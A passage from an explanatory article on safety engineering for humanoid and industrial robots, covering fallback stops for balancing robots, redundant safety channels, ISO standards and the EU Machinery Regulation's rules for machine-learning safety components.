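At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this point is 30 cm ahead of the centre of mass. If a box is in the way, the robot has to take several steps or change direction. A safe set for a walking robot must therefore account for where the robot can put its feet.

The fallback also relies on parts that may have failed. The brakes of an industrial arm typically engage when the power fails, so they don't need working software, but a humanoid needs power, balance sensors and a working controller to stop without falling.

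*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, contains several requirements that are difficult for such robots to meet. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. After a normal stop, the power to the motors must be off. If the robot needs power while it stands still, its control system has to monitor and maintain the stop. A humanoid could sit down before switching off its motors, but to do so after a sudden power failure, it would need a reserve battery that lasts long enough.

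Some manufacturers have started to design robots around this problem. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the US company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid called Digit 5 in September 2026. It uses cameras and other vision-based sensors to watch for people, and it can avoid them, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. A promotional video shows the robot dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner, but not how reliably it detects people.

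Kneeling makes a later fall less dangerous. If the 70 kg robot lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 m, a fall from there releases about 206 joules instead of 550. But the robot has to finish kneeling before a person comes within 1.7 m. If kneeling takes one second and the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to start when they are at least 3.3 m away. Any delay in detecting the person adds to this distance.

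The Italian company Generative Bionics is working on touch as well as vision. Its humanoid, Gene.01, has a skin that detects contact, force and nearby objects, and a safety-critical control system that is independent of the robot's AI, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

### How industry builds a safety function

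A safety function is a protective measure, such as stopping an arm when someone enters its work area, whose failure could increase a risk. In a typical factory, a laser scanner detects the person and a safety controller triggers the stop. These parts are separate from the software that chooses the robot's movements, so the stop works the same way whether a person programmed the movements or a neural network learned them.

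Standards limit how often such a function may fail dangerously. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines performance levels from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has the same limit for functions in frequent or continuous use.

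*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If the robot makes 10,000 movements a day and every mistake is dangerous, the limit for level d allows less than one mistake in about 400 million movements.

Engineers often reach such low rates by using two channels that do the same job. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours on average, and the controller compares them every hour and stops the robot if they disagree. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if just 2% of failures affect both channels at once, for example because dust covers both sensors, both fail together about once in 500,000 hours, which is too often for level d. Two copies of the same neural network would give even less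 protection, because they make the same mistakes on the same image.

Most research filters rely on sensors and networks that lack this kind of evidence. The AEGIS theorem, for example, applies only if the system's networks and cameras have located the obstacle correctly. Hess and colleagues also warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller that the filter supervises.

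A robot can combine the two approaches. A certified scanner and brake stop it if someone comes too close, while a research filter steers it away earlier so that it rarely has to stop. The safety case doesn't depend on the research filter, which is there to improve the robot's performance.

Some systems with this general structure are already in service, including the one that saved the F-16 pilot, though it supervised a human and dealt with a single well-defined hazard, the ground. Agility's robots work in commercial operations run by companies including Amazon and Toyota. Tangermann attributes Digit 5's detection of people to "proprietary AI algorithms", so it is unclear whether the robot uses any of the filters described in the research literature. Hess and colleagues conclude that formally verified filters have worked for systems with few state variables in well-structured surroundings,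 but that industrial adoption is still limited.

### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specifies safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition and incorporates the guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on robots working next to people. The standard suits robot arms, which can stand still without power.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including two-legged ones. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), as of September 2026 this standard had no publication date, and a new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in the final stage of approval. The article summarises a guide that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and other legged robots, none of which had been published.

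Manufacturers aren't waiting for these standards. Robotics & Automation News cites a projection that they will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, while Rachman and colleagues cite one of around 82,000. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. In the EU, a company can sell a machine without following a specific standard, but it must then work out its own way to show that the machine meets the legal requirements.

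### EU rules for safety components that learn

The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation's definition of a safety component includes software, so a safety filter sold separately could be one. It has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A second category covers such systems when they are built into a machine.

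Products in these two categories need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products against EU law. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that this assessment is compulsory for only six categories of product. The table shows how the rules differ.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Person detector or safety controller that follows EU-recognised standards covering all relevant requirements | The manufacturer may do so |
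| Person detector or safety controller that doesn't | A notified body |
| Self-evolving system that ensures a safety function | A notified body |
| Machine outside all the listed categories | The manufacturer |

A learned policy doesn't put a robot in the self-evolving categories if other parts ensure all its safety functions. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the policy separate from the safety functions. But if a robot's behaviour is self-evolving, its control system must meet further requirements even when the learned part has no safety function. For example, the robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The control system must also be able to record data on its safety software's decisions and keep them for one year.

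The regulation prohibits any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. This affects filters that adjust themselves during operation, such as ACoFi, which reduces its safety correction after a series of accurate predictions. A manufacturer using ACoFi would have to show that these reductions can't create a hazard, perhaps by setting a minimum correction that is safe on its own.

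The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving behaviour". A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the term more broadly, to include networks whose weights no longer change. Under the broader reading, almost any neural network with a safety function would need a notified body. The regulation refers to a "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which fits the narrow reading better but doesn't settle the question.

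In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which largely removes machinery from the direct scope of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

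The amendment keeps the start date of 20 January 2027. Until the EU recognises specific standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act to show they meet the corresponding requirements.

### Can a learned component carry a safety function?

One argument for learned safety components is that they can detect things conventional sensors miss. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane at shin height detects someone's legs but not an arm reaching over a table. It also can't distinguish a person from a box, so the robot has to slow down for both. A camera with a neural network can be better at detecting the arm and at telling people from boxes. EU law allows such a component to perform a safety function if it passes the required assessment.

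The main objection is that nobody can write down exactly what the network has learned. Hess and colleagues note that the safety argument then depends on the training data, which rarely include enough unusual situations and may become outdated. Testing alone can hardly make up for this. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running around the clock would take about four months, and a significant change to the network could require the test to start again.

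ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for supervision that keeps the AI within fixed limits, possibly with a backup that doesn't use AI. Designers of a factory robot could apply the same idea by letting a learned detector trigger extra stops but never cancel one triggered by a certified scanner. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still provides the protection that the safety case relies on.

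A detector that can only trigger stops works well for a robot arm, where an unnecessary stop only causes a delay. A walking robot can fall when it stops, so its detector also needs a limit on false alarms.
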